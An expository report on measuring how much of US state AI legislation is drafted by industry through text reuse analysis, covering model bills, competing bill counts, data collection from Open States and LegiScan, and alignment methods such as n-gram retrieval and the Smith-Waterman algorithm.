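# Measuring industry authorship in AI legislation through text reuse analysis

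## Model bills and the question of who wrote a law

State legislatures write most American law on insurance, employment, consumer protection and crime. They also write most of the country's law on artificial intelligence, because Congress has passed only narrow statutes on it. Some of the text in their bills comes from outside the legislature. A *model bill* is a template that a company, trade group or advocacy group drafts for introduction in several legislatures. Legislators in different states file it under their own names, often without saying where they got it. In *industry drafting*, a company or trade group writes the text and a legislator introduces all or part of it.

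*Text reuse* means that the same or nearly the same wording appears in two documents. Text reuse analysis uses software to find such passages across thousands of bills by comparing each bill with known model bills and with other bills. In its best-known result, a 2019 newspaper investigation counted more than 10,000 bills copied from model bills over eight years. The method finds copied passages well. Whether it can also measure how much of a state's AI law was written by industry is a harder question that depends partly on how a bill becomes law.

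### From draft to law

Anyone can give a legislator a draft bill, including a constituent, a state agency or a lobbyist. In most states, a legislative office then puts the text into the state's own form by renumbering sections, substituting the state's usual definitions and fitting the bill to the existing code. A model bill may therefore look rather different by the time the public first sees it. The sponsor files the bill, and it receives a number. Many states accept filings before the session opens. Texas legislators had filed over 30 AI-related bills by November 20, 2026, for a session that starts on January 12, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026), a newsletter from a firm that tracks legislation for clients.

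The bill next goes to a committee, which may hold a hearing, amend the text, send it on or let it die. If the committee sends it on, the full chamber votes, and a bill that passes goes through the same steps in the other chamber (Nebraska has only one). If the second chamber changes the text, the two must agree on a single version before the governor signs or vetoes it. In most states a bill also becomes law if the governor does nothing by a deadline. MultiState reports that California's legislators considered 96 AI-related bills in 2026 and passed fewer than half of them through both chambers, leaving Governor Gavin Newsom until September 30 to decide on those that passed.

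The text can change at each of these steps. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act drew attention in 2025 for the duties it would have placed on companies, but legislators removed many of them before passing it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, on condition that the legislature later amend it to match California's law almost exactly. Outside wording can enter as a complete bill before filing, or during committee amendments as a single *carve-out*, a provision that exempts certain products, firms or situations. Outside wording can also move quickly. A working group convened by Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, published recommended legislation in March 2026. By May 8 the state Senate had voted 34 to 1 for a rewrite of Colorado's AI law, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026),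 a review by Engine, an advocacy group for startups.

Legislators have practical reasons to accept ready-made text. Texas's legislature meets in regular session for at most 140 days every two years, and New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year. Michael Squires, who worked on the 2019 investigation at *The Arizona Republic*, told journalists at a training session that many legislatures are part-time and "they don't have much staff," according to the National Press Foundation's summary, *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022). He said members want something to point to when they run for re-election, and a model bill gives them a finished product that usually fits their politics and may introduce them to donors. This is a reporter's judgment, but text reuse analysis can test it. If Squires is right, copying should be heavier where legislatures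 have less staff.

Much of the borrowing also happens between states. According to *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, legislators "often borrow or mimic ideas and legislation from other states." They presumably do this more when the subject is new and technical, since few legislative offices have anyone who could define a "frontier model" or an "automated decision system" from scratch.

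### Who writes model bills

The best-known writer of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that brings state legislators together with corporate members. Its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, finalized in August 2024, would let a company apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", under which the state reduces its regulatory demands for a set period, scope and number of users while the company tries out a product. This arrangement is known as a regulatory sandbox. On the left, the State Innovation Exchange does similar work, although Squires thought the left "far less effective" at it. The National Press Foundation also lists think tanks such as the Goldwater Institute and religious groups such as the Alliance Defending Freedom.

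Trade groups write model bills for their members, and individual companies write them too. Workday, which sells human-resources software, wrote one for bills on AI in employment decisions. Unions and civil rights groups on the other side of these debates do similar work. The California Labor Federation sponsored a 2025 bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated decisions, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has published a model Online Civil Rights Act. Official and quasi-official bodies also draft legislation. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, helped write the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and lending across the country, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, made up of state regulators, drafts model insurance laws.

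A model bill is not evidence of anything improper. Seat belt laws are nearly identical in many states, with little objection. The usual complaint is about secrecy. When a model changes hands, Squires said, "almost without exception, there is no reporting of that." California is a partial exception, because its committee analyses name the outside group that sponsors a bill. In most states, readers have to infer who drafted a bill from its text and whatever else is on file.

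### Five claims that are easily run together

The statement that lobbyists wrote a state's AI law bundles together five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Two texts share wording.
2. The two texts have a common source.
3. One text came from the other.
4. A company or trade group wrote the source.
5. Industry's text changed the law.

Software can detect shared wording directly, but shared wording may mean very little. Most bills on opioids contain the same standardized definition of an opioid, as the National Press Foundation points out, so two bills can share it even if their sponsors never saw each other's bills. Lawyers call such standard wording *boilerplate*.

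Two drafters are unlikely to write the same forty words independently, so a long and unusual passage that appears in two bills probably has a common source. That source could be a model bill, but it could also be a federal statute, an older state law or a technical standard. Laws that Montana and Texas passed in 2025 both refer to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, so any phrases they share about managing risk might come from that framework.

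Showing that one text came from another requires dates, and sometimes further evidence. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, reproduces the text that California had adopted for frontier models and that New York was about to adopt. The wording alone cannot show which state's version the Massachusetts drafters used. Dates can at least rule out some routes. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that several state efforts "appear to be influenced by" ALEC's model AI act, and mentions Utah and Texas as the states with sandboxes. But Utah enacted its sandbox in March 2024, five months before ALEC finished its model, so any wording the two share more likely passed from Utah to ALEC.

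The Massachusetts bill also shows that copying does not necessarily indicate industry drafting. The bill plainly copies California's 2025 statute, but comparing the two texts cannot show whether any company helped write the original. Public support does not settle the question either. Engine recounts that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's frontier model bill in 2026 after opposing similar efforts elsewhere, but a company may endorse a text it had no part in writing.

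Another claim is that industry's involvement changed the law. A bill that a trade group demonstrably wrote has no such effect if it dies in committee or passes without the group's provisions. Even when those provisions survive, the legislature might have written equivalent ones unprompted, in which case industry supplied the wording without changing the law's substance. This is the hardest of the five claims to support, and text comparison contributes least to it. Industry can also change the law without leaving any wording behind. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after sustained political pressure and a federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined, and pressure of that kind produces no matching passages.

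### How many AI bills there are

Published counts of the AI bills that states introduced in 2025 range from 210 to more than 1,200. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups, published the lowest count, 210 bills in 42 states, in *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025). MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 1,136 bills by November 21, of which states had enacted 136, or 12 percent. By the end of the year the totals had reached 1,208 and 144, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' association, listed 1,033 bills.

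Most of the gap comes from differences in what each organization counts as an AI bill. Gluck and colleagues looked for bills that could affect companies building or using AI. They left out changes to criminal statutes, bills that mention AI only in passing, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment and public education. MultiState combines the bills it tracks for clients with very different interests, so its total includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees, as well as budget items that pay for AI courses.

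Even if everyone counted only bills that concern business, their totals would differ. About a quarter of the Future of Privacy Forum's 210 bills place no obligation on industry, mostly because they deal with government's own use of AI. In a supplement, Gluck and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the bills on NCSL's much longer list, roughly 300, place obligations on industry. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, who also rely on NCSL, report 589 "private sector" bills for the same year.

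Success rates also depend on how bills and laws are counted. New York and several other states use *companion bills*, in which each chamber gets its own copy of one proposal. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills on introduction but one law on enactment, which makes the success rate look lower than it is. The pairs also complicate text reuse analysis, because they match almost perfectly but the match is not evidence of outside authorship. The meaning of "enacted" varies too. Gluck and colleagues apply it to bills that had passed both chambers, whether or not the governor had signed them. Of their 20 enacted bills, nine were still waiting for a signature, and Newsom later vetoed at least one, a bill on children's use of chatbots.

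Counts for 2026 are higher than those for 2025 for bills introduced and, at midyear, slightly lower for laws. NCSL's tracker listed over 800 bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia by March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Around midyear, Engine put the total at more than 1,500 in 45 states. These numbers may not be comparable with those for 2025, partly because trackers can either recount bills carried over from the previous year or leave them out. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, 23 of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let first-year bills carry over.

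In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. His center at New York University counted 159 for all of 2025, 15 more than MultiState did. The final figure for 2026 will be higher than his midyear count because California signed more laws in September.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited a total of 1,200 state bills in March 2026 as evidence that the states were going in fifty directions and that Congress should override them. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, replied that of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, only 33 regulate developers or businesses deploying AI. Hayden has the stronger argument, because bills that fail bind nobody. Copying further complicates the patchwork argument, because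 bills from a shared template differ less than their number suggests. CCIA observed in 2025 that legislators borrow from one another, but warned in December 2026 of "increasingly fragmented requirements". Both can be true if states copy a template and then change the definitions, which often determine a company's compliance costs.

The share of AI bills attributed to industry depends largely on which list of bills a researcher uses as the total. Fifty copied bills would be 24 percent of the Future of Privacy Forum's list and 4 percent of MultiState's.

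## Collecting the bills and the model texts

A text reuse study needs a collection of AI bills and a set of model bills to compare them with. The AI bills are public records, and collecting them mostly takes patience. Model bills are private documents that their authors may publish, share with a few legislators or never release, so every study so far has worked with an unknown fraction of them.

### Where the bill texts come from

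Each legislature posts bills on its own website in its own format, so most researchers rely on one of two services that gather them. Open States began at the Sunlight Foundation, a government transparency nonprofit, and Plural Policy, a bill-tracking company, now runs it. Its *scrapers*, programs that copy data from web pages, collect every bill they can reach on each legislature's site. LegiScan, a similar service, supplied the 2019 newspaper investigation with nearly a million bills from 2010 to October 2018, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom that worked on the investigation with USA TODAY and *The Arizona Republic*. The bills in the AI legislation library that Brown University (2026) opened in March also come from LegiScan.

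Estimates of the yearly number of state bills differ. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a description of matching software that fellows at the University of Chicago built in 2015, gives roughly 70,000. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), a conference paper on the same software, gives "at least 45,000". Dee and Garlick (2024) worked with 1.591 million state bills and resolutions from 2009 to 2023, or about 106,000 a year. Their count is higher partly because it includes resolutions, most of which have no legal force. The 1,208 AI bills that MultiState counted for 2025 equal between 1 and 3 percent of any of these yearly totals.

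Both services have less complete coverage for earlier years. LegiScan had only a limited number of bills from 2008 and 2009. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used about 500,000 Open States bills from 2008 to 2015 and removed entries that had no text. It found that the years available varied by state, with the fullest coverage after 2011. One of its tests gives a rough idea of what else was missing. The study could match only 1,000 of 1,573 bills from NCSL tables that dealt at least partly with 2011 or later.

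Missing bills do less harm if they are missing at random. Linder and colleagues saw no reason to expect bias as long as the scrapers work, since a scraper tries to take every bill on a site. But scrapers work better in some states than in others, which could cause bias if the worst websites belong to legislatures with little staff, since these also have the most reason to accept ready-made text. An old set of grades gives little support for that pattern. Open States' *Open Legislative Data Report Card*, first published in 2013, gave an A to New Hampshire, despite its legislators' token pay. California got a D and Massachusetts an F, partly because Massachusetts posted scanned images that the scrapers could not use.

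Several states improved their grades soon afterwards, and Massachusetts may have fixed its site since. It is still worth checking by hand because it has so many AI bills. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, found 119 there between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, more than in any other state except New York. The study left out Puerto Rico, whose bills are generally in Spanish.

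File formats also cause errors. Some states publish structured files, which label the parts of a bill. Others publish PDFs, which mainly record where characters sit on a page. Text extracted from a PDF often includes line numbers, headers and footers. A line number in the middle of a sentence interrupts a run of matching words, so a program that looks for exact runs may miss the match.

Losing the markings is probably worse. A bill that amends an existing law typically strikes through the words it would delete and underlines the words it would add. Pham and colleagues warn that software may miss these marks in a PDF. Without them, old and new words run together, and a bill that repeals an exemption can look like a bill that creates one. Some legislatures also use the same marks for changes to existing law and for changes since the bill's previous version.

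### Several versions of one bill

Researchers also have to decide which version of a bill to compare. The New York State Senate's *Bills and Resolutions API* explains that the state's data service marks amended versions in a bill's print number. LegiScan's *Full Text Search* lets users filter by stage, such as "introduced", "engrossed" (one chamber has passed the bill) or "enrolled" (both have).

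Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill. This suits a survey of what legislatures are considering, but it can mislead a study of who wrote the text. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* describes how the bill that became the federal Affordable Care Act began as seven pages on mortgage assistance for service personnel and ended as 900 pages on health care. The introduced version contains nothing on health policy, and the final version alone does not show when any passage was added.

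A study of industry drafting therefore needs at least the introduced and final texts of each bill. The introduced text is the closest to whatever an outsider gave the sponsor, and comparing it with the final text shows how much of that language remained. Intermediate versions can show the stage at which a carve-out was added.

Keeping every version creates duplicates, so a researcher has to count each bill only once, no matter how many of its versions match a model. Legislators also create duplicates when they file a bill again in a later session. Many states reintroduce bills almost in full, sometimes automatically. Data Science for Social Good left comparisons within a state out of its first release because they took so long to run.

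### Where the model bills come from

The Chicago fellows started with more than 1,500 model bills, most from a handful of lobbying groups, and later expanded the collection to 2,400. They collected some themselves and took others from groups such as ALEC Exposed, a project of the Center for Media and Democracy that publishes ALEC's models to criticize them. Eugenia Giraudy, one of the fellows, said the team concentrated on ALEC and its liberal counterpart, the State Innovation Exchange, according to StateScoop's *Researchers develop new program for tracking influence in state bills*.

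InformationWeek's *Data for Good* objected that a collection with so much material from ALEC Exposed could carry political bias. The objection is fair for comparisons of totals, because a collection heavy with ALEC's texts cannot show whether conservative groups' models circulate more than liberal ones. A match between a bill and an ALEC model is still real, whoever collected the model.

The newspaper team searched more widely. A dozen statehouse reporters checked interest groups' websites and old news coverage, interviewed lobbyists and lawmakers, and found more than 2,100 model texts. The main advantage of this approach is that interviews can turn up texts that aren't on any website. The Center for Public Integrity still describes the list as "far from complete" because many groups keep their model texts private.

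Political scientists have also used leaks. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) draws on internal ALEC documents from 1995. For *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (2015), Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin digitized nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals and compared them with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. A leak can include texts that an organization never meant the public to see, but it covers only one organization and nothing written after the leak.

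Public collections also go out of date, because organizations withdraw models. ALEC Exposed's *ALEC Castle Doctrine* records ALEC's statement that its "Stand Your Ground" text, on the use of deadly force in self-defense, is no longer one of its model bills. About two dozen states had passed such laws by 2016, nearly all in similar language. A researcher who copied only ALEC's current list would find no source for these laws, so a usable collection needs dated copies of old models as well as current ones.

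The collection of model texts for AI legislation is tiny. Pham and colleagues compared their bills with three, from ALEC, the Lawyers' Committee and Workday. They had Workday's only because a news organization, Recorded Future News, had obtained it.

### The ceiling that missing models set

If a model is not in the collection, no bill can match it. The effect is easy to put in numbers. Let *N* be the number of bills that legislators really copied from model bills, *C* the share of those bills whose model is in the collection, and *R* the share of the remaining matches that the software catches. The study then finds

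*N* × *C* × *R*

copied bills, leaving aside false matches. Suppose that legislators copied 100 bills, that the researchers hold the models for 40 of them, and that the software catches 90 percent of what it could catch. The study reports 36. Perfect software would raise this only to 40. Researchers can estimate *R* by planting or hand-checking known copies, but they have no comparable way to estimate *C*, since a model that nobody has seen leaves no record of its absence. Counts such as the newspapers' 10,000 are therefore minimums.

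The ceiling is probably lower for some authors than for others. An advocacy group usually wants attention for its proposals, and both ALEC and the Lawyers' Committee put their AI models on the web. A company that approaches a few legislators about an exemption has much less reason to publish its draft. A study of industry drafting that relies on public models will therefore tend to overstate the role of advocacy groups and understate that of individual companies.

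Comparing bills with each other gets around part of the problem. In 2015 the Chicago fellows ran a Wisconsin abortion bill, SB 179, through their software. The best match was a passage in a 2012 Louisiana bill, identical except for misspellings and differences such as "16" for "sixteen". Bills with nearly identical wording had appeared in 41 states. The software had no model text to connect them to, but according to StateScoop, a simple Google search traced some of the language to a group that claims fetuses can feel pain 20 weeks after conception.

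Such families seem to be common. *The Legislative Influence Detector* reports 45,405 instances of text reuse between bills and 14,137 between model bills and bills. The larger number shows how much copying a study would overlook if it compared bills only with known model bills. It does not measure how many model bills are missing, because many of the matches between bills must come from states copying one another's laws.

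### Rebuilding a model from its copies

If several bills descend from one lost template, their shared wording should reveal much of what the template contained. Eytan Adar, a professor at the University of Michigan, called this the "Dark Corpora" problem. Burgess, Giraudy and Adar (2016), in *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, built a system called LobbyBack to solve it. In outline, it works as follows:

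1. It compares bills with one another, with no model involved, and finds passages that they share.
2. It gathers into groups the bills that resemble one another more than chance would explain.
3. It discards boilerplate and keeps long passages that bear on the bills' subject, even if they differ in detail.
4. Within each group, it goes through the bills sentence by sentence, using a method from DNA analysis to put corresponding sentences in order.
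5. From the matching sentences it writes a single standard version, the *prototype*, which is its best guess at the lost template.

Suppose three states' bills require employers to notify workers of an automated decision, in sentences that are identical except that two allow 30 days and one allows 60. Lining up the sentences shows this difference, and 30 days is the better guess for the original because two of the three bills have it. Real groups of bills differ in more places, since each legislature's drafting office changes terms and section numbers in its own way.

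Burgess and colleagues applied LobbyBack to more than 550,000 state bills. To see whether the resulting groups of bills corresponded to real templates, the team compared them with more than 1,800 model bills from various lobbying organizations. Of these model bills, 360, or about one in five, matched a group, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lobbyists' model legislation unmasked* (2016). Burgess and colleagues also report that LobbyBack reconstructs model legislation accurately, which researchers can check by comparing its prototypes with known models.

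Some of the models outside the 360 may never have reached a legislature, and others may have produced a single bill, which cannot form a group, so the figure does not mean that the method fails four times out of five. It also does not include the number of groups with no known model behind them, which would indicate how much model legislation remains hidden.

A prototype also doesn't identify its author. Adar said that in the obvious cases the team could be certain of the source, "but we can't always confirm." A group may also have formed because states copied a statute, as with the Massachusetts bill on frontier models, and its prototype would then resemble that statute. The method is weakest where a company wants one exemption in one state, because there are no similar bills to group, and it is of little use early in a campaign, before a template has spread. It is useful for giving an investigator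 a text to search for and a list of sponsors to ask.

### Choosing which bills count as AI bills

A study of AI legislation has to decide which bills to include. Selecting every bill that contains the words "artificial intelligence" misses bills on facial recognition or automated decisions that never use the phrase, and includes bills that mention AI only in passing. Pham and colleagues give the example of an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. They dealt with such cases mainly by requiring a minimum number or density of AI terms.

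Even careful rules let odd bills through. Their examples of AI health legislation include a 2024 Virginia bill whose title concerns having a physician on duty in every emergency department. It was probably included because Virginia bills reprint the section of the code they amend, and the section on hospitals already had a passage about patients' use of AI assistants. Reprinted law can also produce false signs of copying, because every bill that amends the same section repeats it.

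Titles and official summaries are no more reliable. *Analysis of State-Level Legislative Process in Enhanced Linguistic and Nationwide Network Contexts* (Davoodi and Goldwasser, 2024) found that they can be missing, misleading or vague, and that each state names and categorizes bills in its own way. It is better to search the full text with a keyword rule and then have people read some of the results. Reading every bill is slow. Brown's project had trained 22 students to assess bills against 159 questions, and by March 2026 they had finished around 100. But researchers can estimate how often the rule errs in each direction by reading a random sample of the bills it accepted and another of those it rejected.

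Omnibus bills, which combine many subjects in one text, are harder to handle. Pham and colleagues excluded 89 budget bills for this reason. The exclusion simplifies the collection but may remove some of the provisions that matter most. LegBranch describes how members of Congress attach their proposals to larger bills as "hitchhikers", where they are much less visible. A trade group that wants an exemption to go unnoticed might well use a state budget in the same way.

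One alternative is to keep long bills but trim them to the passages around AI terms, as Pham and colleagues did with other lengthy bills. However, an exemption may sit in a definitions section many pages from the nearest mention of AI, and trimming would remove it.

The vocabulary also changes from year to year. Pham and colleagues' terms for 2023 to early 2025 included "automated decision systems", "deep fake" and "large language model". Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that in 2026 legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills on catastrophic risks from foundation models. Most of these bills presumably still contain "artificial intelligence", but bills on chatbots or pricing algorithms may not. If the search terms are out of date, the number of copied bills will appear to fall when legislators have only changed their words. Researchers can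 avoid this by adding new terms as they appear, keeping the old ones and rerunning the whole list for every year.

The model bills are another source of search terms. If a company's template regulates "consequential decisions" and never mentions AI, a search without that phrase will miss the copies, and the software will never compare them with the template.

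## Finding shared passages

Finding shared wording by comparing every text with every other quickly becomes impractical, because a collection of *n* texts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) split 28,891 bill versions from a single Congress (2009–2010) into 119,704 distinct sections, since federal drafting rules call for one proposal per section. Those sections make 7.2 billion pairs. The 500,000 state bills that Linder and colleagues used make about 125 billion pairs, even without being divided into sections.

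Each close comparison is also slow, because the standard method fills in a table with one cell for every pair of words, one from each text. The average state bill has 1,205 words, according to Burgess and colleagues, so comparing two average bills takes about 1.45 million cells. Data Science for Social Good estimated that using this method on its whole collection could take thousands of years.

Researchers therefore work in two stages. In *candidate retrieval*, a fast search selects pairs of texts worth comparing closely. In *local alignment*, a slower program finds the best-matching passages in each pair, allowing for small differences. Wilkerson and colleagues aligned only about 1.6 million of their 7.2 billion pairs, or one in 4,500. The alignment program never runs on pairs that retrieval drops, so any shared passages in them are missed.

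### Retrieval by shared n-grams

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. The eight-word phrase "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision", which follows wording in Workday's model bill, contains four 5-grams, from "the controlling factor in making" to "in making a consequential decision". Two texts that share a long passage share many n-grams, and a computer can look up n-grams far faster than it can align texts.

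The lookup relies on *hashing*. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number and always gives the same number for the same text, so the program can compare short numbers instead of strings of words. Wilkerson and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They hashed every 10-gram in the 119,704 sections into a fixed number of bins.
2. They discarded any 10-gram that was alone in its bin. It occurs only once, so no two sections can share it.
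3. For each remaining 10-gram they listed the sections that contain it, wrote out every pair of sections on the list, and counted how many 10-grams each pair shared.
4. They ignored 10-grams that occurred more than 100 times, on the assumption that such common wording has little to do with a bill's policy.
5. They kept the pairs that shared at least five 10-grams.

Sometimes two different 10-grams fall in the same bin, which lets a few useless 10-grams past step 2. Later steps remove them, so these collisions add a little running time but lose no matches. On a five-year-old computer cluster, retrieval took 33 minutes and alignment took 28. An off-the-shelf plagiarism program would have needed more than 2,000 hours on one small rented server.

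The filter is strict. A run of 14 identical words contains exactly five 10-grams and just passes. But if a drafter changes every tenth word of a passage, no 10-gram survives, even though 90 percent of the words are the same. Linder and colleagues thought the rule too restrictive for state bills, since 50 legislatures format their texts differently and each inserts its own state's name. Wilkerson and colleagues got the same results when they repeated their validation with 5-grams, but their bills all came from one legislature with one set of drafting habits, so this is weak evidence that 10-grams would work as well as 5-grams on state bills.

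The limit in Step 4 removes routine legal language from one Congress, but it could also remove the most successful model bills from a collection covering 50 states. The Wisconsin abortion bill that the Chicago fellows traced was nearly word-for-word identical to a Texas bill and to 72 others, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Data match*. If a collection held two versions of each of those 74 bills, the shared wording would occur 148 times and the filter would remove it.

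For a small set of documents, counting shared n-grams can be enough. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the 5-, 8- and 10-word sequences shared by pairs of guidance documents on AI in schools, and gives an example of copying between a template from the education initiative TeachAI and the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. Longer sequences produce fewer chance matches, but edits to the text are more likely to remove the real ones. For example, the invented clause "a controlling factor in making any consequential decision" differs from the Workday wording by two small words, but the two clauses share no 5-gram because their longest common sequence is the four words "controlling factor in making".

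### Retrieval by search engine

Linder and colleagues used Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, to choose which bills to align. Elasticsearch can take a whole document as its query and return the most similar documents. From each bill, it selected the 5-grams with the 25 highest *tf-idf* scores, which favor phrases that are frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. It then ranked the other bills by their similarity to that list, and the team kept the top 500. With 500 candidates per bill, 500,000 bills require at most 250 million alignments.

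The cap of 500 candidates per bill seems generous. Most of the pairs that got through shared very little text, with a median alignment score of 18, the score for six matching words in a row under the team's scoring. Linder and colleagues also tried keeping 1,000 candidates per bill and found that fewer than 500 of them ever had a modest or large score. This test cannot show whether the search engine ranked any real copies below the thousandth place.

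LobbyBack, which Burgess and colleagues built to reconstruct lost templates, queries Elasticsearch similarly but with stricter settings. Each query contains the 100 highest-scoring sequences of four to eight words. A document must match at least half of them, and the search returns at most 100 documents.

The result depends on which document is the query. If a long omnibus bill contains a short model bill, it will include nearly all of the model's distinctive phrases, but few of the omnibus bill's phrases will be in the model. Burgess and colleagues therefore average the scores from the two directions. When searching for copied models, it is probably better to use the model as the query, because the phrases that Elasticsearch picks from a long bill may all come from parts that nobody copied.

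### Why word order and location matter

The quickest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share and ignore the order, an approach called a *bag of words*. In an example from Data Science for Social Good, it treats "I kicked the ball" and "kicked the I ball" as the same. This is a serious weakness for bills, since two bills on automated hiring will both mention employers, applicants, decisions and notice, whoever drafted them. Linder and colleagues point to earlier work that sorted 4,447 bills in Congress by vocabulary and got the best results with 64 topics, an average of nearly 70 bills per topic, which is too coarse to pick out a single proposal.

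Comparing whole documents can obscure a shared passage, even when the program respects word order. A *global* alignment matches two texts from beginning to end and penalizes every difference. A *local* alignment looks for the best-matching stretch and ignores the rest. Wilkerson and colleagues illustrate the advantage of local alignment with a provision on break time for nursing mothers. It appeared in S. 1244, a Senate bill of June 2009 that died in committee, and a very similar provision became law in the Affordable Care Act in 2010. The matching passage covers only 59 percent of the section in one text and 55 percent in the other, so a global comparison would rate the two sections as rather different.

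The same property makes local alignment suitable for finding a carve-out, which may be a single sentence in a thirty-page bill.

### The Smith-Waterman algorithm

Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published the usual method of local alignment in 1981, for comparing genetic sequences. It needs three numbers: a reward for two words that match, a penalty for two that differ, and a penalty for a *gap*, where one text has a word that the other lacks. The program lays one text along the rows of a chart and the other along the columns. Each cell *H*(*i*, *j*) then holds the score of the best alignment that ends at word *i* of the first text and word *j* of the second. Its value is the largest of four quantities:

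- *H*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + the match score if the two words are the same, or + the mismatch score if they differ
- *H*(*i* − 1, *j*) + the gap score, which skips a word in the first text
- *H*(*i*, *j* − 1) + the gap score, which skips a word in the second text
- 0

The mismatch and gap scores are negative. The zero makes the method local because the program drops an alignment when its score would fall below zero, and can start a new one at the next matching word. A poorly matching stretch earlier in the bill therefore never lowers the score of a good match later.

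Suppose a match adds 2 points and a mismatch or a gap subtracts 1. The chart below compares the Workday wording, down the side, with the invented copy, along the top. It omits the row of zeros above and the column of zeros to the left.

| | a | controlling | factor | in | making | any | consequential | decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| controlling | 0 | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
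| factor | 0 | 1 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 3 | **6** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| making | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | **8** | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| consequential | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | **9** | 8 |
| decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | **11** |

The row for "the" stays at zero because the copy does not contain that word. "Controlling" matches and scores 2, and the next three matches raise the score to 4, 6 and 8. The model then has "a" where the copy has "any". Counting this as a mismatch gives 8 − 1 = 7, while reaching the same cell through a gap gives only 6, so the program uses the mismatch. "Consequential" and "decision" also match, raising the score to 9 and then 11, the highest value in the chart.

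To recover the passage, the program starts at the 11 and retraces its choices until it reaches a zero. The bold cells show the path, which runs from "controlling" to "decision" with one substitution.

The last three words of the invented paraphrase "the main basis for a consequential decision" match the model and score 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Both clauses also begin with "the", but connecting that word to the rest would add three mismatches and a gap, losing 4 points to gain 2. The program therefore leaves it out, and the score stays at 6. Any two bills that happen to contain "of this section" would score as much, so the score alone cannot distinguish a careful rewording of a key clause from a coincidence.

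The example also shows that an alignment score can miss a change in meaning. The copy changes "the controlling factor" to "a controlling factor", which arguably widens the bill, since a decision can have several controlling factors. This change does not lower the score, because the best alignment begins one word later. Furnas makes a similar point in *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment* about changing a single "shall" to "may", which can alter what a provision requires but counts as one ordinary mismatch. The scores measure only how much wording two texts share, so somebody still has to read the passage to see whether the law is the same.

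### Choosing the scores

With 2 points for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an alignment gains points over any stretch where more than a third of the words match. Other scores allow more or fewer mismatches, and the teams have used different ones. Data Science for Social Good's description of its software gives the scores in the example. Linder and colleagues used 3 for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a gap, which the Chicago team had chosen by tuning the software on 165 bills hand-labelled by experts. Wilkerson and colleagues aligned characters instead of words, with scores that are fairly standard in genetics.

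| Where the scores come from | Unit | Match | Mismatch | Gap | Score of the copy | Score of the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago software, 2015 description | word | 2 | −1 | −1 | 11 | 6 |
| State bills, 2008 to 2015 | word | 3 | −2 | −3 | 16 | 9 |
| Congress, 2009 to 2010 | character | 2 | −1 | −5 to open, −0.5 to continue | about 100 | about 50 |

A score of 100 therefore means a long shared passage in one study and part of a sentence in another, so readers can't compare the studies' scores directly.

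Opening a gap carries a larger penalty than continuing one because people who amend bills tend to insert or delete several words at once. A flat penalty per word would lower the score as much for one long insertion as for many scattered changes. Linder and colleagues adopted the same refinement. In the nursing provision, the Senate bill required employers to "make reasonable efforts to provide" a private place, while the final law simply required them to provide one. Skipping about 50 characters lowers the score by roughly 30 points, which the next 15 matching characters restore, so the program reports one continuous passage. It finds the common source of the two provisions but skips a change that made the duty stricter.

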